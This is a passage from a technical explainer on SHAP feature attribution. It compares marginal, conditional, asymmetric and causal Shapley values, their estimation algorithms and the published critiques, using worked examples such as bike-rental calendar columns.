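If p is 500 and q is 100, season gets 125 and month gets −75, whereas conditional SHAP gives each 25 whatever p and q are. The marginal scores still add up to 50, so strange predictions for impossible rows can only move credit between the inputs. These predictions may also cancel out, as they do in the model that returns 500 whenever season and month disagree. Its permutation scores were hugely inflated, but marginal SHAP gives each column 25, the same as conditional SHAP.

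### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the conditional value function. But their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, simplifies the calculation by computing marginal values instead.

The algorithm has two parts. One reduces the number of groups to evaluate, which is 16 for four inputs but more than a billion for 30. Kernel SHAP samples some of the groups and fits a linear regression to their v(S), with one coefficient per input. It weights each group by

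(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. For four inputs, groups of one or three get a weight of 1/4, and groups of two get 1/8. The fit also has to match the average prediction when no inputs are known and the actual prediction when all are. With every group included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

The other part estimates v(S). Kernel SHAP takes rows from the training data, overwrites the known columns with the values from the row being explained, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. This would give the conditional value if the inputs were independent. Aas and colleagues point out that no other step of the algorithm assumes independence, so a better estimate of v(S) can replace this one without changing the rest.

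The documentation for the Python package SHAP describes the same step as simulating a "missing" input with values from a background dataset. By default, Kernel SHAP evaluates 2M + 2,048 samples per explanation and selects only the top ten inputs. That limit became the default in version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* date to March 2025. In a table with 30 columns, many correlated inputs may therefore get no credit because each has a small share.

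The choice of background data also affects the scores. By default, the SHAP package's standard tool for hiding columns in a table keeps at most 100 background rows. In the bike-rental example, a random sample of 100 days will not be exactly half warm, which typically shifts season's score of 50 bikes by about 5.

### Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP is a faster algorithm for decision trees, forests and boosted trees. It has two modes, which treat correlated inputs differently.

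The interventional mode computes marginal SHAP from a background dataset. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, a 2022 paper that proves how the algorithm works, describes it as altering inputs without regard to their joint distribution. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

The path-dependent mode needs no background data. It sends the row down each tree. At a split on a left-out input, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that took it.

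This accounts for correlation in only one direction. Suppose a tree splits first on season and then, for warm-season days, on whether the temperature is above 15°C. In the training data, each season has half the days, and 90% of warm-season days are above 15°C, compared with 10% of cold-season days. If the algorithm knows only that the season is warm, it gives the branch above 15°C a weight of 90%, which is the correct conditional probability. If it knows only that the temperature is above 15°C, it still gives each season a weight of 50%, although such a day has a 90% chance of being in the warm season. The scores therefore depend on which input the tree splits on first. If a tree never splits on month, month gets a score of zero, as in marginal SHAP.

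Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, tested how close Tree SHAP's estimates come to true conditional averages. They trained an accurate decision tree on 10,000 rows with three normally distributed inputs, so they could calculate the true averages exactly. Tree SHAP's estimates were far from these averages, but a different estimate came very close. It is based on the share of training rows that ended up in a leaf, out of all those that satisfy the leaf's conditions on the known inputs.

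Since version 0.47, Tree SHAP's default setting has been "auto", which uses the interventional mode if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The change list for the SHAP 0.53.0 release candidate includes no change to this rule. Two analysts can therefore get different scores from the same model and the same version of the package because only one of them supplied background data. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode by default.

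### Estimating conditional values

Conditional SHAP needs the average prediction over rows that match the known inputs. This is simple for the bike-rental model, because half of all days match a July day's season exactly. With temperature, humidity and wind speed all known to a decimal place, there may be no matching day at all. Aas and colleagues propose several ways to estimate the average:

- Gaussian: assume that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, estimate their means and covariances, and draw the unknown inputs from the distribution this implies. For example, if two inputs have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and one of them is 2, the other has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19.
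- Gaussian copula: convert each column to a normal shape according to its ranks, draw values as above, and convert them back. This works better for skewed columns, but still assumes that a normal distribution describes how the columns depend on each other.
- Nearby rows: weight each training row by how close its values are to the known ones, and take the unknown columns from the rows with the most weight. If the analyst makes the definition of "close" wide enough, every row counts equally and the method turns into ordinary Kernel SHAP.

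The nearby-rows method works well when few inputs are known, but when many are known, hardly any rows are close. Aas and colleagues therefore also combine the methods, using nearby rows when up to three inputs are known and one of the normal-based methods otherwise.

Exact copies are also a problem here because the Gaussian formula and the distance measure for nearby rows both require the inverse of a covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when the known inputs include two identical columns.

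*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) adds two more classes of methods. Generative methods use decision trees or a neural network to learn to produce realistic values for the unknown columns. They can handle categories such as season, which methods based on the normal distribution can't do directly.

Regression methods estimate v(S) without producing rows. For each group of inputs, they train a new model to predict the original model's output from those inputs alone. A well-trained model estimates v(S) directly because the conditional average is the prediction with the lowest mean squared error. With M inputs, this takes 2^M − 2 models, or 1,022 for ten inputs. A single model can instead be trained on copies of the data with different columns blanked out, but 1,000 training rows then become 254,000 with eight inputs and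 more than 65 million with 16.

Olsen and colleagues recommend a method that assumes a distribution if the analyst knows roughly what that distribution is. Otherwise they recommend a generative method, or a regression of the same type as the model being explained. Regressions are often slow to train but explain each row quickly, while methods that draw rows are generally faster to train but slower to explain each row.

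The newest approach, in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026), avoids most of the training by using TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training, so it can serve as the regression for every group.

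On abalone data with eight inputs, this method cut the computing time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes and was 3.3% more accurate than the best earlier method. On census data with 14 inputs, it took three days instead of 35 and was slightly less accurate. The new times are for a graphics processor and the old ones for an ordinary processor, so part of the saving comes from the hardware.

In Olsen and Christensen's results for wine data, where the model being explained was a random forest, TabPFN's error was at least 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regression and 0.145 for ignoring the correlations. These results don't support their claim that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it isn't the best. The error is the squared gap between the full prediction and the estimated v(S). The conditional average minimises it by definition, so a low error shows only that a method estimates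 conditional SHAP well.

### Kernel SHAP against the conditional methods

Aas and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data. The simplest test had three normally distributed inputs with the same correlation between each pair, which they varied from 0 to 0.98. The outcome was the sum of the inputs plus a little noise, and they fitted a linear regression to 2,000 rows. They repeated this ten times, explained 100 new predictions each time, and measured the average distance between the estimated and true Shapley values.

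Ordinary Kernel SHAP did well when the inputs were independent, but every alternative did better once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate, as expected with normally distributed inputs. Kernel SHAP was also less accurate than the conditional methods when the inputs were skewed or formed two clusters, and when the model was boosted trees trained on an outcome that changed in steps. In the tests with boosted trees, Tree SHAP was slightly better than Kernel SHAP for two of the three input distributions and worse for the third.

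A harder test had ten skewed inputs, one of which had no effect on the outcome, and a boosted-tree model.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Nearby rows | 0.307 |
| Nearby rows and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Nearby rows and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

In all these tests, Aas and colleagues define the "true" values as conditional SHAP values, so Kernel SHAP's error is mostly the difference between the two value functions. If they had used marginal SHAP values instead, Kernel SHAP would have been nearly perfect and the alternatives would have been wrong.

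A version with two inputs shows how large the difference is. Let the model be x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Marginal SHAP gives the first input x₁. Conditional SHAP gives it

x₁ + ½ρ(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose ρ is 0.5, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0. Marginal SHAP gives the two inputs scores of 2 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives them 2.5 and −0.5. The second input's conditional score is negative because x₂ is lower than 1, the value you would expect if you knew only that x₁ was 2.

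At a correlation of 0.05, the average gap between the two kinds of score is about 0.03, compared with a typical score of about 0.8. The threshold in the three-input test therefore shows which method comes closest to conditional SHAP, not where Kernel SHAP becomes badly wrong. In the two-input version, the gap is largest at a correlation of about 0.67 and then shrinks, because the two inputs become nearly identical and have equal weights. If the model used only one of them, the gap would keep growing.

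Aas and colleagues also compared Kernel SHAP with one of their combined methods on real bank data. A boosted-tree model predicted mortgage defaults from 28 inputs that summarised a year of account balances and transactions. The two methods gave mostly similar values for inputs that were almost independent of the rest, but very different values for inputs with many correlations. For one customer, the same group of inputs lowered the predicted risk more than any other group according to Kernel SHAP, and raised it the most according to the combined method. Aas and colleagues trust their own result more because of the simulations, but the simulations support it only if the reader wants conditional values.

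### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Most SHAP software reports scores without a measure of uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a global version of conditional SHAP. This version scores each group of inputs by how much using them to predict the model's output reduces the mean squared error. An input's importance is the Shapley value calculated from these group scores.

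In the bike-rental example, each calendar column scores 833 and dry day scores 400, the same as a forest's split-based scores. Averaging the sizes of the local conditional SHAP values reverses the ranking, giving 16.7 for each calendar column and 20 for dry day, because squaring increases the calendar's advantage.

Gnasso tested the intervals on a linear model with five normally distributed inputs and 500 rows. A 95% interval should contain the true importance in 95% of repetitions. With independent inputs, the intervals contained it in 91% to 96% of repetitions. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the rates for those two fell to 73% and 68%, while the other inputs were mostly unaffected. The calculated standard errors were too small for the correlated pair, and Gnasso reports that a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. The theory also assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover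 a column like season.

Another of Gnasso's simulations compares the two value functions on the model 2x₁ + x₃. The model ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁.

| Input | Marginal importance | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.00 | 2.72 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.28 |
| x₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

x₁ contributes a variance of 4, and x₂ on its own explains 64% of that, or 2.56. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing, so its average contribution is 1.28, halfway between 2.56 and 0. x₂ was significant in all 60 repetitions of the conditional test but in only 5% of repetitions of the marginal test, about the rate expected by chance.

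The model in this simulation doesn't use x₂ at all, so the conditional result doesn't show "model-internal feature use", although Gnasso says it does. In each of Gnasso's two real datasets, on concrete strength and California house prices, all eight inputs were significant. This shows that they carry information about the model's predictions, but not that the model relies on every one of them. For inputs with correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either reporting one score for the whole group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

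## The dispute over marginal and conditional attribution

If the bike-rental model uses only the season column, the month column gets a marginal SHAP score of 0 on a dry July day and a conditional score of 16.7. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about which score is right. Much of the disagreement is about what an attribution should describe, but both methods also have faults that matter for any purpose.

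### Leaving an input out as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the value entered into a program. In the world, the date determines the season, but a clerk can type "summer" beside a January date because nothing inside the program connects the two columns. Within the program, each column is a cause of the output but not of any other column.

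Causal inference distinguishes observing a value from setting it. An analyst who observes that the month is July also learns something about the season, but typing July into the month column reveals nothing about the season column, which keeps its value. For a program's inputs, the marginal value function is exactly the average output after setting the known columns. The other columns keep their correlations with each other and lose only their correlations with the set columns.

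Janzing and colleagues object that conditional SHAP credits inputs the model doesn't use, such as month when the model uses only season. They argue that Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition is wrong and that the marginal values Kernel SHAP computes to approximate it are right. In their view, better estimates of conditional values, like those of Aas and colleagues, therefore make the explanations worse.

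One advantage of the argument is that it doesn't require knowing what causes what outside the computer. But it only shows how to intervene on a program. It leaves open whether the reader wants to know about the program or about bike rentals, and whether the program's output for an input that combines January with summer is worth knowing.

### Rows that cannot occur

Aas and colleagues objected to marginal values because they depend on such rows. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) go further, arguing that a model's formula is a poor guide to its behaviour. If n columns carry only k separate facts, n − k equations hold on every real row. The three calendar columns carry one fact, so two equations hold, s − m = 0 and m − d = 0. Adding a multiple of either left-hand side to the model leaves its predictions on real rows unchanged. For example,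 adding 100(m − s) to a model that uses season turns it into one that uses month, which changes its marginal scores but not its conditional ones.

Janzing and colleagues consider this correct because the two programs respond differently to a mistyped season. But someone can use the same freedom to hide something. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The altered network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its overall marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

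They also tested marginal and conditional SHAP on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 columns. In a normal row, every column is a noisy copy of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five columns are copies of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, classified every row correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should rank those five columns highest. Marginal SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often.

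A row that combines known columns from one row with unknown columns from another often mixes zeros and ones. Such a row really is an outlier, and the forest is right to flag it, so bad extrapolation is probably not the main cause here. But the seventh column, say, then gets credit for not matching values that came from a different row. Frye and colleagues call the marginal explanation plainly incorrect. That is fair if the question is why the row being explained is unusual among real rows, but less clearly so if the question is how the forest responds to altered inputs.

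Another of their experiments shows that when a model is good, its conditional scores can measure what the inputs reveal about the outcome itself. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from whether that person had taken each of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten inputs, and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. In theory, as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional value function approaches the true probability of the outcome given the known inputs. For a poor model there is no such guarantee, and the scores describe only what the inputs reveal about its predictions.

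Marginal scores can also look odd when averaged into shares of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues give an example with two inputs, which can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Mortality rises with both, but among equally ill patients it falls slightly as treatment increases. Treatment gets a negative marginal share, as if the model would predict better without it, because the calculation gives too much weight to combinations that are rare in the data. They also found a large negative share in real data on abalone, where seven of the inputs are closely related weights and lengths.

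### Which properties each version keeps

Defenders of SHAP often cite Shapley's proof that only one rule has his four properties. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that this proof does little to settle which scores to use, because a model can be turned into a game in many ways, each giving different scores. They restate the properties as requirements on the model's formula and check which versions meet them. One version, which they call Baseline Shapley, takes the values of unknown inputs from a single reference row that the analyst chooses. Averaging it over randomly drawn reference rows gives marginal SHAP.

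| Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input that the formula ignores gets zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| The scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores | Yes | Yes | No, by their account |
| Inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores | Yes, if their reference values are equal | Only if the data treat them alike | No |
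| If raising an input never lowers the prediction, raising it never lowers its score | Yes | Yes | No |

The last failure is that a feature's conditional score can fall when its value and the prediction both rise. Take the model 100x + y and three equally likely rows, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The conditional score of y is 16.1 in the row (1, 0) but −7.9 in the row (1, 1), where both y and the prediction are higher. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so a y of 0 implies a high prediction. A reader who took the scores as a description of the formula would conclude that raising y lowers the prediction. The marginal scores of y in the same two rows are −0.67 and 0.33, which increase with y, as the prediction does.

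The counterexample for sums of models is weaker. Sundararajan and Najmi score one model with y as the only player, another with x as the only player, and their sum with both. If both inputs are players in all three cases, the conditional scores for the two models add up to the scores for their sum. The example shows a separate problem, that scores depend on which inputs the analyst includes.

Janzing and colleagues reject the complaint that interchangeable inputs can get different scores, which also applies to marginal SHAP. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs that can each be 1 or 2, and both are 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of rows and the second in only 20%, they score 0.1 and 0.8. This seems right for a method that explains the difference from the average, because the second input is 2 much less often.

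Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a lasso on ten measurements of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven inputs. Correlation could explain this, but the credit could also come from how they estimated the conditional averages. They used only patients whose values matched exactly, and with precise measurements there may be only one such patient. The first input added then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every input the same score. They note that adding a tiny amount of noise would give body mass index and sex identical scores. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

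Baseline Shapley avoids this dispute by filling in absent features from a single reference row, which the analyst can choose to suit the question. For a refused loan applicant, the reference could be an approved applicant of the same age, so that age receives no attribution. The method can still produce impossible rows. If the reference is a January day, explaining a July day requires running the model on a row that combines the month of January with July's season.

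### Faults in both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional values require modeling how all the inputs relate to each other, which can be harder than building the model being explained. They also depend on which inputs the analyst lists, even when some are copies of others.

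This second fault does not show up in the bike-rental model, because dry weather adds 40 rentals whatever the season. Suppose instead that a model predicts 200 rentals on warm, dry days and 100 on all others. On a warm, dry day, the prediction is 75 rentals above the average, and these are divided among the inputs. If the inputs are month and dry day, each gets 37.5. If the analyst adds a season column that copies month, then month and season get 16.7 each and dry day gets 41.7. Month and season together now get 33.3, less than the 37.5 that month got alone, even though the model's predictions are the same.

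The same thing happened in Chen and colleagues' mortality model. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of inputs to explain, the conditional scores of the other inputs fell. Kumar and colleagues worry that two auditors checking the same model for discrimination would report different numbers if one listed a sensitive input and its perfect stand-in while the other listed only the sensitive input.

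They again object to marginal values because computing them relies on impossible rows. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the kind of rows Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

Some of their objections apply even when the inputs are independent. If a model multiplies three independent inputs that each average zero, Shapley values split the prediction equally whatever the values are, so inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1 each get a third. A score also doesn't show what to change. For the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a person with x = 1 gets a score of +2. That person might try to raise x further, but the prediction is already at its maximum.

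Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not suitable as a general solution for measuring feature importance. Their examples support the narrower conclusion that people can't use the scores to answer several of the questions they bring to them, such as what an applicant should do next. The scores may still be useful for answering other questions.

### True to the model or true to the data

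Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg, give roughly that reply, arguing that marginal and conditional attribution are each right for a different purpose. They test this with one experiment for each.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" (Chen et al., 2020) compares marginal and conditional SHAP scores in a case where a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what would change the decision. The paper trains a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default. For each applicant, it ranks the inputs once by marginal score and once by conditional score. It then works down each ranking, replacing up to ten inputs, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fall much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

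This result was close to certain in advance. In a logistic regression, setting an input to its average lowers the log odds by the input's weight times its distance from the average. That is its marginal score, so no other ranking could lower the log odds faster. The experiment shows that the conditional ranking does much worse in practice, because it spreads credit to inputs that the model barely uses. It doesn't show what an applicant should do, because it changed each input while holding the others fixed, and someone who earns more also has a lower debt-to-income ratio.

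The second experiment, on biological discovery, used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random as causes and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. After training a lasso, they ranked the genes by average SHAP score and counted how many of the 40 appeared by each position in the list. A random ranking would place about 4 of them in the first 100. Marginal and conditional SHAP both did better than that, and conditional SHAP found more of the causal genes.

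The likely reason is that the lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops the causal gene, that gene has a weight of zero and a marginal score of zero. Conditional SHAP gives some credit to the causal gene, but also to other genes that are merely correlated with it. This helps in choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, but the score doesn't distinguish the causal gene from the correlated ones.

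Sharing weight among correlated inputs during training worked about as well. When Chen and colleagues did this by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, marginal SHAP also recovered more of the causal genes. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours on a laptop. So conditional SHAP may not be the most practical method even when the question is about the data.

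### Causal order as a third answer

Marginal and conditional SHAP both average over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the date determines the month and the month determines the season, an analyst might prefer to count only the orders that add the date before the month and the month before the season. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) proposes this restriction. It keeps the conditional value function but drops Shapley's symmetry property, so two inputs with the same information can get different scores.

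On a dry July day, placing date before month and month before season gives date all 50 of the calendar columns' credit, because month and season add nothing once the date is known. Dry day keeps its 20. The method also works when the analyst knows only part of the order. If the analyst knows only that month comes before season, three orders of the calendar columns remain, and averaging over them gives date 16.7, month 33.3 and season 0.

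This order is justified because the month is calculated from the date and the season from the month. Correcting a wrong date at the source therefore corrects all three columns, while relabelling a season leaves the date unchanged. Frye and colleagues also allow the opposite choice, which puts immediate causes before root causes and gives season the whole 50. The causal relationships are the same in both, and the choice depends on whether the reader wants the origin of the information or its last step.

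A wrong order doesn't show in the result, because the scores still add up to 70 and the predictions are the same. Real data can't correct the mistake either. When three columns always agree, the records look the same whichever column determines the others. The order is hardly in doubt for calendar columns, but income might affect health or health might affect income. Some other factor might also affect both, in which case the input that goes first gets credit for that factor's influence. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

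They do credit the method with fixing the problem of copies, since a copy placed after its original gets zero and, they write, leaves the other scores unchanged. But the other scores can change if every permitted order has equal weight. In the example of warm, dry days, adding season after month gives season zero but raises dry day's score from 37.5 to 41.7, because month now comes before dry day in two thirds of the orders instead of half.

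Frye and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a neural network that predicted income with 85% accuracy. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other inputs, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional SHAP but the largest score of any input under the causal order, worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Sex therefore predicts income quite well on its own, because it is correlated with several later inputs. The analysts chose the order on the assumption that sex causes the differences in those inputs.

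In 2020, Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which use causal knowledge in a different way. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that calculates them. The user puts the inputs in a causal order, grouping those that share a place in it, and states for each group whether an outside factor causes the correlations within it. The method then calculates what the model would predict, on average, if someone intervened in the world to set the known quantities. Setting a quantity changes its effects but not its causes. For example, setting the date changes the month and the season, but setting the season doesn't change the date or the month.

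The table applies both methods to the calendar columns on a July day, with date before month before season.

| Weights (a, b, c) | Asymmetric: season, month, date | Causal: season, month, date |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 50 | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 50 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0, 0, 50 | 5.6, 13.9, 30.6 |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0, 0, 50 | 33.3, 8.3, 8.3 |

Asymmetric Shapley values can't distinguish the four models because they use only real rows. Causal Shapley values can, but they again use impossible rows. For example, setting the season to "summer" without changing the date produces summer days in January.

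### When the outcome causes the inputs

In medicine, the outcome often causes the measurements. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how this can make conditional scores misleading. In the paper's example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

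Suppose the glucose reading is 125. If the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 96%. If the patient ate 80 grams, it is about 0.1%, because breakfast accounts for the high reading. A large breakfast therefore lowers the predicted risk once the glucose level is known, and conditional SHAP gives it a negative score. A reader might wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. This is an example of collider bias, where two unrelated causes become correlated once their common effect is known.

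Martin and Haufe propose a method that treats the input being scored as observed and the other inputs as if someone had set them. If a doctor set the glucose level, breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its positive score, including the part that comes from correcting for breakfast. Martin and Haufe report that causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative score. Asymmetric Shapley values give it zero if breakfast comes before glucose in the order.

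A score of zero correctly indicates that breakfast is not associated with diabetes, but it misdescribes the prediction model, which relies on the breakfast column when using the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe define their scores from the actual outcome rather than a particular model's output, so they aren't proposing a correction to SHAP's description of a model.

The scores also need not add up to the effect they are meant to explain. Suppose the date drives bike rentals through the weather, and the month and season columns are only labels. For a July day, the method assigns 50 to the date, 25 to the month and 16.7 to the season. The total is 91.7, although the warm half of the year accounts for only 50 rentals above the average.

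The method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities cause which, and it fits two models for every combination of an input and a set of other inputs. Martin and Haufe tested it on real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations earlier research had worked out, with one protein as the outcome. For two of the proteins, the new scores were closer than conditional scores to the association between that protein alone and the outcome. This is what the method should do, but nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so the test can't show that the new scores are more accurate.

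### Whether conditional SHAP gives stable rankings

Caraker and colleagues claim that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't make rankings stable when correlated inputs have equal causal effects. Their proof reuses the column-swapping argument from their theorem on rankings and adds the condition that the inputs' positions in the causal graph are interchangeable.

Caraker and colleagues' proof requires a model with unequal conditional scores, but no such model exists for perfect copies. Kumar and colleagues show that two identical inputs receive equal exact conditional values, whatever the model. The inputs therefore tie after every retraining, so the ranking is stable but incomplete. This doesn't contradict Caraker and colleagues' theorem, which covers only correlations below 1, but it limits how far the theorem applies to calendar columns.

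The theorem holds for near-copies, but it leaves out how small the differences between their scores can become. For example, if a model returns the first of two normally distributed inputs, each with a variance of 1, the standard deviations of their marginal SHAP scores are 1 and 0. With conditional SHAP, they are 0.63 and 0.45 at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.51 and 0.50 at a correlation of 0.99. If a retrained model returned the second input instead, the order would reverse in both versions, but all the credit would move with marginal SHAP and hardly any with conditional SHAP.

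Caraker and colleagues didn't test conditional SHAP in their experiments. They compared two estimators that they call marginal and interventional Tree SHAP. The SHAP package's interventional mode computes marginal values, and they don't say which setting produced the values they call marginal. Neither mode of Tree SHAP computes exact conditional values. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the interventional mode isn't the theoretical conditional method and that their test isn't definitive, but their abstract states the claim without these caveats.

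With 20 boosted models for each setting and a correlation of 0.9, the two estimators gave these rates of reversal between retrained models:

| Coefficients of the two inputs | "Marginal" | "Interventional" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 47.9% | 33.7% |
| 1.10 and 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

Caraker and colleagues conclude that both estimators fail or succeed together, although the middle row shows a sizeable difference between them. The sudden drop to zero is also doubtful, because elsewhere they report a reversal rate of 48% for the same correlation and the same gap between coefficients, and say that the coefficients must differ by almost a factor of two before the ranking becomes stable. Only the proof, therefore, supports the claim about conditional SHAP.

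### The question each version answers

The versions give different scores because they measure different things. The last column gives their calendar scores for a dry July day when the model uses only season. The causal methods again assume that date comes before month and month before season, and cc-Shapley assumes that the date affects rentals.

| Version | Question | Season, month, date |
|---|---|---|
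| Marginal SHAP | How does the program's output change when someone overwrites this column and leaves the others alone? | 50, 0, 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | How much does learning this value change the best guess of the program's output? | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| Asymmetric values | How much does this value add to what its causes have already revealed? | 0, 0, 50 |
| Causal Shapley values | How would the program's output change if someone set this quantity in the world? | 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
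| cc-Shapley | What does this value reveal about actual rentals when someone has set the other quantities? | 16.7, 25, 50 |

An engineer needs the marginal scores to find out what happens if the season column fails, but the conditional scores are more useful to a bike company deciding which calendar column to keep, because they show that the three columns are interchangeable.

A discrimination audit may need to determine both whether the program reads the sex column and whether its predictions depend on information that a person's sex reveals. Marginal SHAP addresses the first question, as does overwriting the column and rerunning the program. In the census experiment, the altered network had a marginal score of zero for sex while its predictions were almost unchanged, so an auditor who asked only the first question would have cleared it. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite mistake,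 where an auditor sees a large conditional score and accuses a model of using an input that it never reads.

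## Date, month and season

In the bike-rental model, season, month and date are copies of one another. In real calendar data, the date determines the month and season, but neither of those determines the date.

Almost every table of dated records has columns like date, month and season, because analysts can compute several from one timestamp. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, call calendar information the most common categorical input added to forecasting models. These columns also make a good test case because the relation between them is exact and known before anyone collects data.

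### Two seasons of two months

Suppose a year has two seasons of two equally likely months, and rentals depend only on the month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Cold | Cold | Warm | Warm |
| Rentals | 100 | 120 | 200 | 220 |

A model with no inputs predicts the average, 160, so its squared error is the variance, (60² + 40² + 40² + 60²)/4 = 2,600. A model that has only the season predicts 110 or 210 and is always off by 10, so its squared error is 100. A model that has the month makes no errors, with or without the season.

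Season therefore scores 0 when the model is refitted without it, and month scores 100. Neither score includes the remaining 2,500, because the model can get it from either column when the other is missing. Month scores 100 because it also separates the months within a season. If the two columns were exact copies, both would score 0.

A Shapley split divides all of the variance between season and month. Season adds 2,500 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 1,250. Month adds 2,600 if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so it gets 1,350.

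| | Season | Month | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting without it | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley split of the variance | 1,250 | 1,350 | 2,600 |

Month was bound to rank above season here. A model can learn everything from the month that it can learn from the season, whatever its other inputs, so an exact measure of information can never rank season higher. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it measures how much the months within a season differ. With little data, the order can still reverse, because a model has to estimate twelve monthly levels but only four seasonal ones.

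Permutation importance offers no such guarantee, because it scores whatever the fitted model happens to use. These three models make the same predictions on every real day:

| How the model uses the columns | Season's score | Month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Month only | 0 | 5,200 |
| Season for the gap of 100, month for the gap of 20 within each season | 5,000 | 200 |
| Gap of 100 shared equally, month for the gap of 20 | 1,250 | 1,450 |

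Conditional SHAP, averaged over days in the usual way, ranks season and month equally. In month 4 the prediction is 60 above average, with 25 assigned to season and 35 to month. In month 3 the prediction is only 40 above average. Season again gets 25, but month gets only 15 because it partly corrects the season's overestimate. The cold months mirror these scores, so each column has an average absolute score of 25.

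Adding a date column changes the scores again. If the model can derive the month from the date, refitting without month now gives month a score of 0, and the same method gives season and date 0 as well. The Shapley values become 833 for season and 883 each for month and date. Whether the model can derive the month depends on how the analyst codes the date.

### Trend, cycle and stand-in

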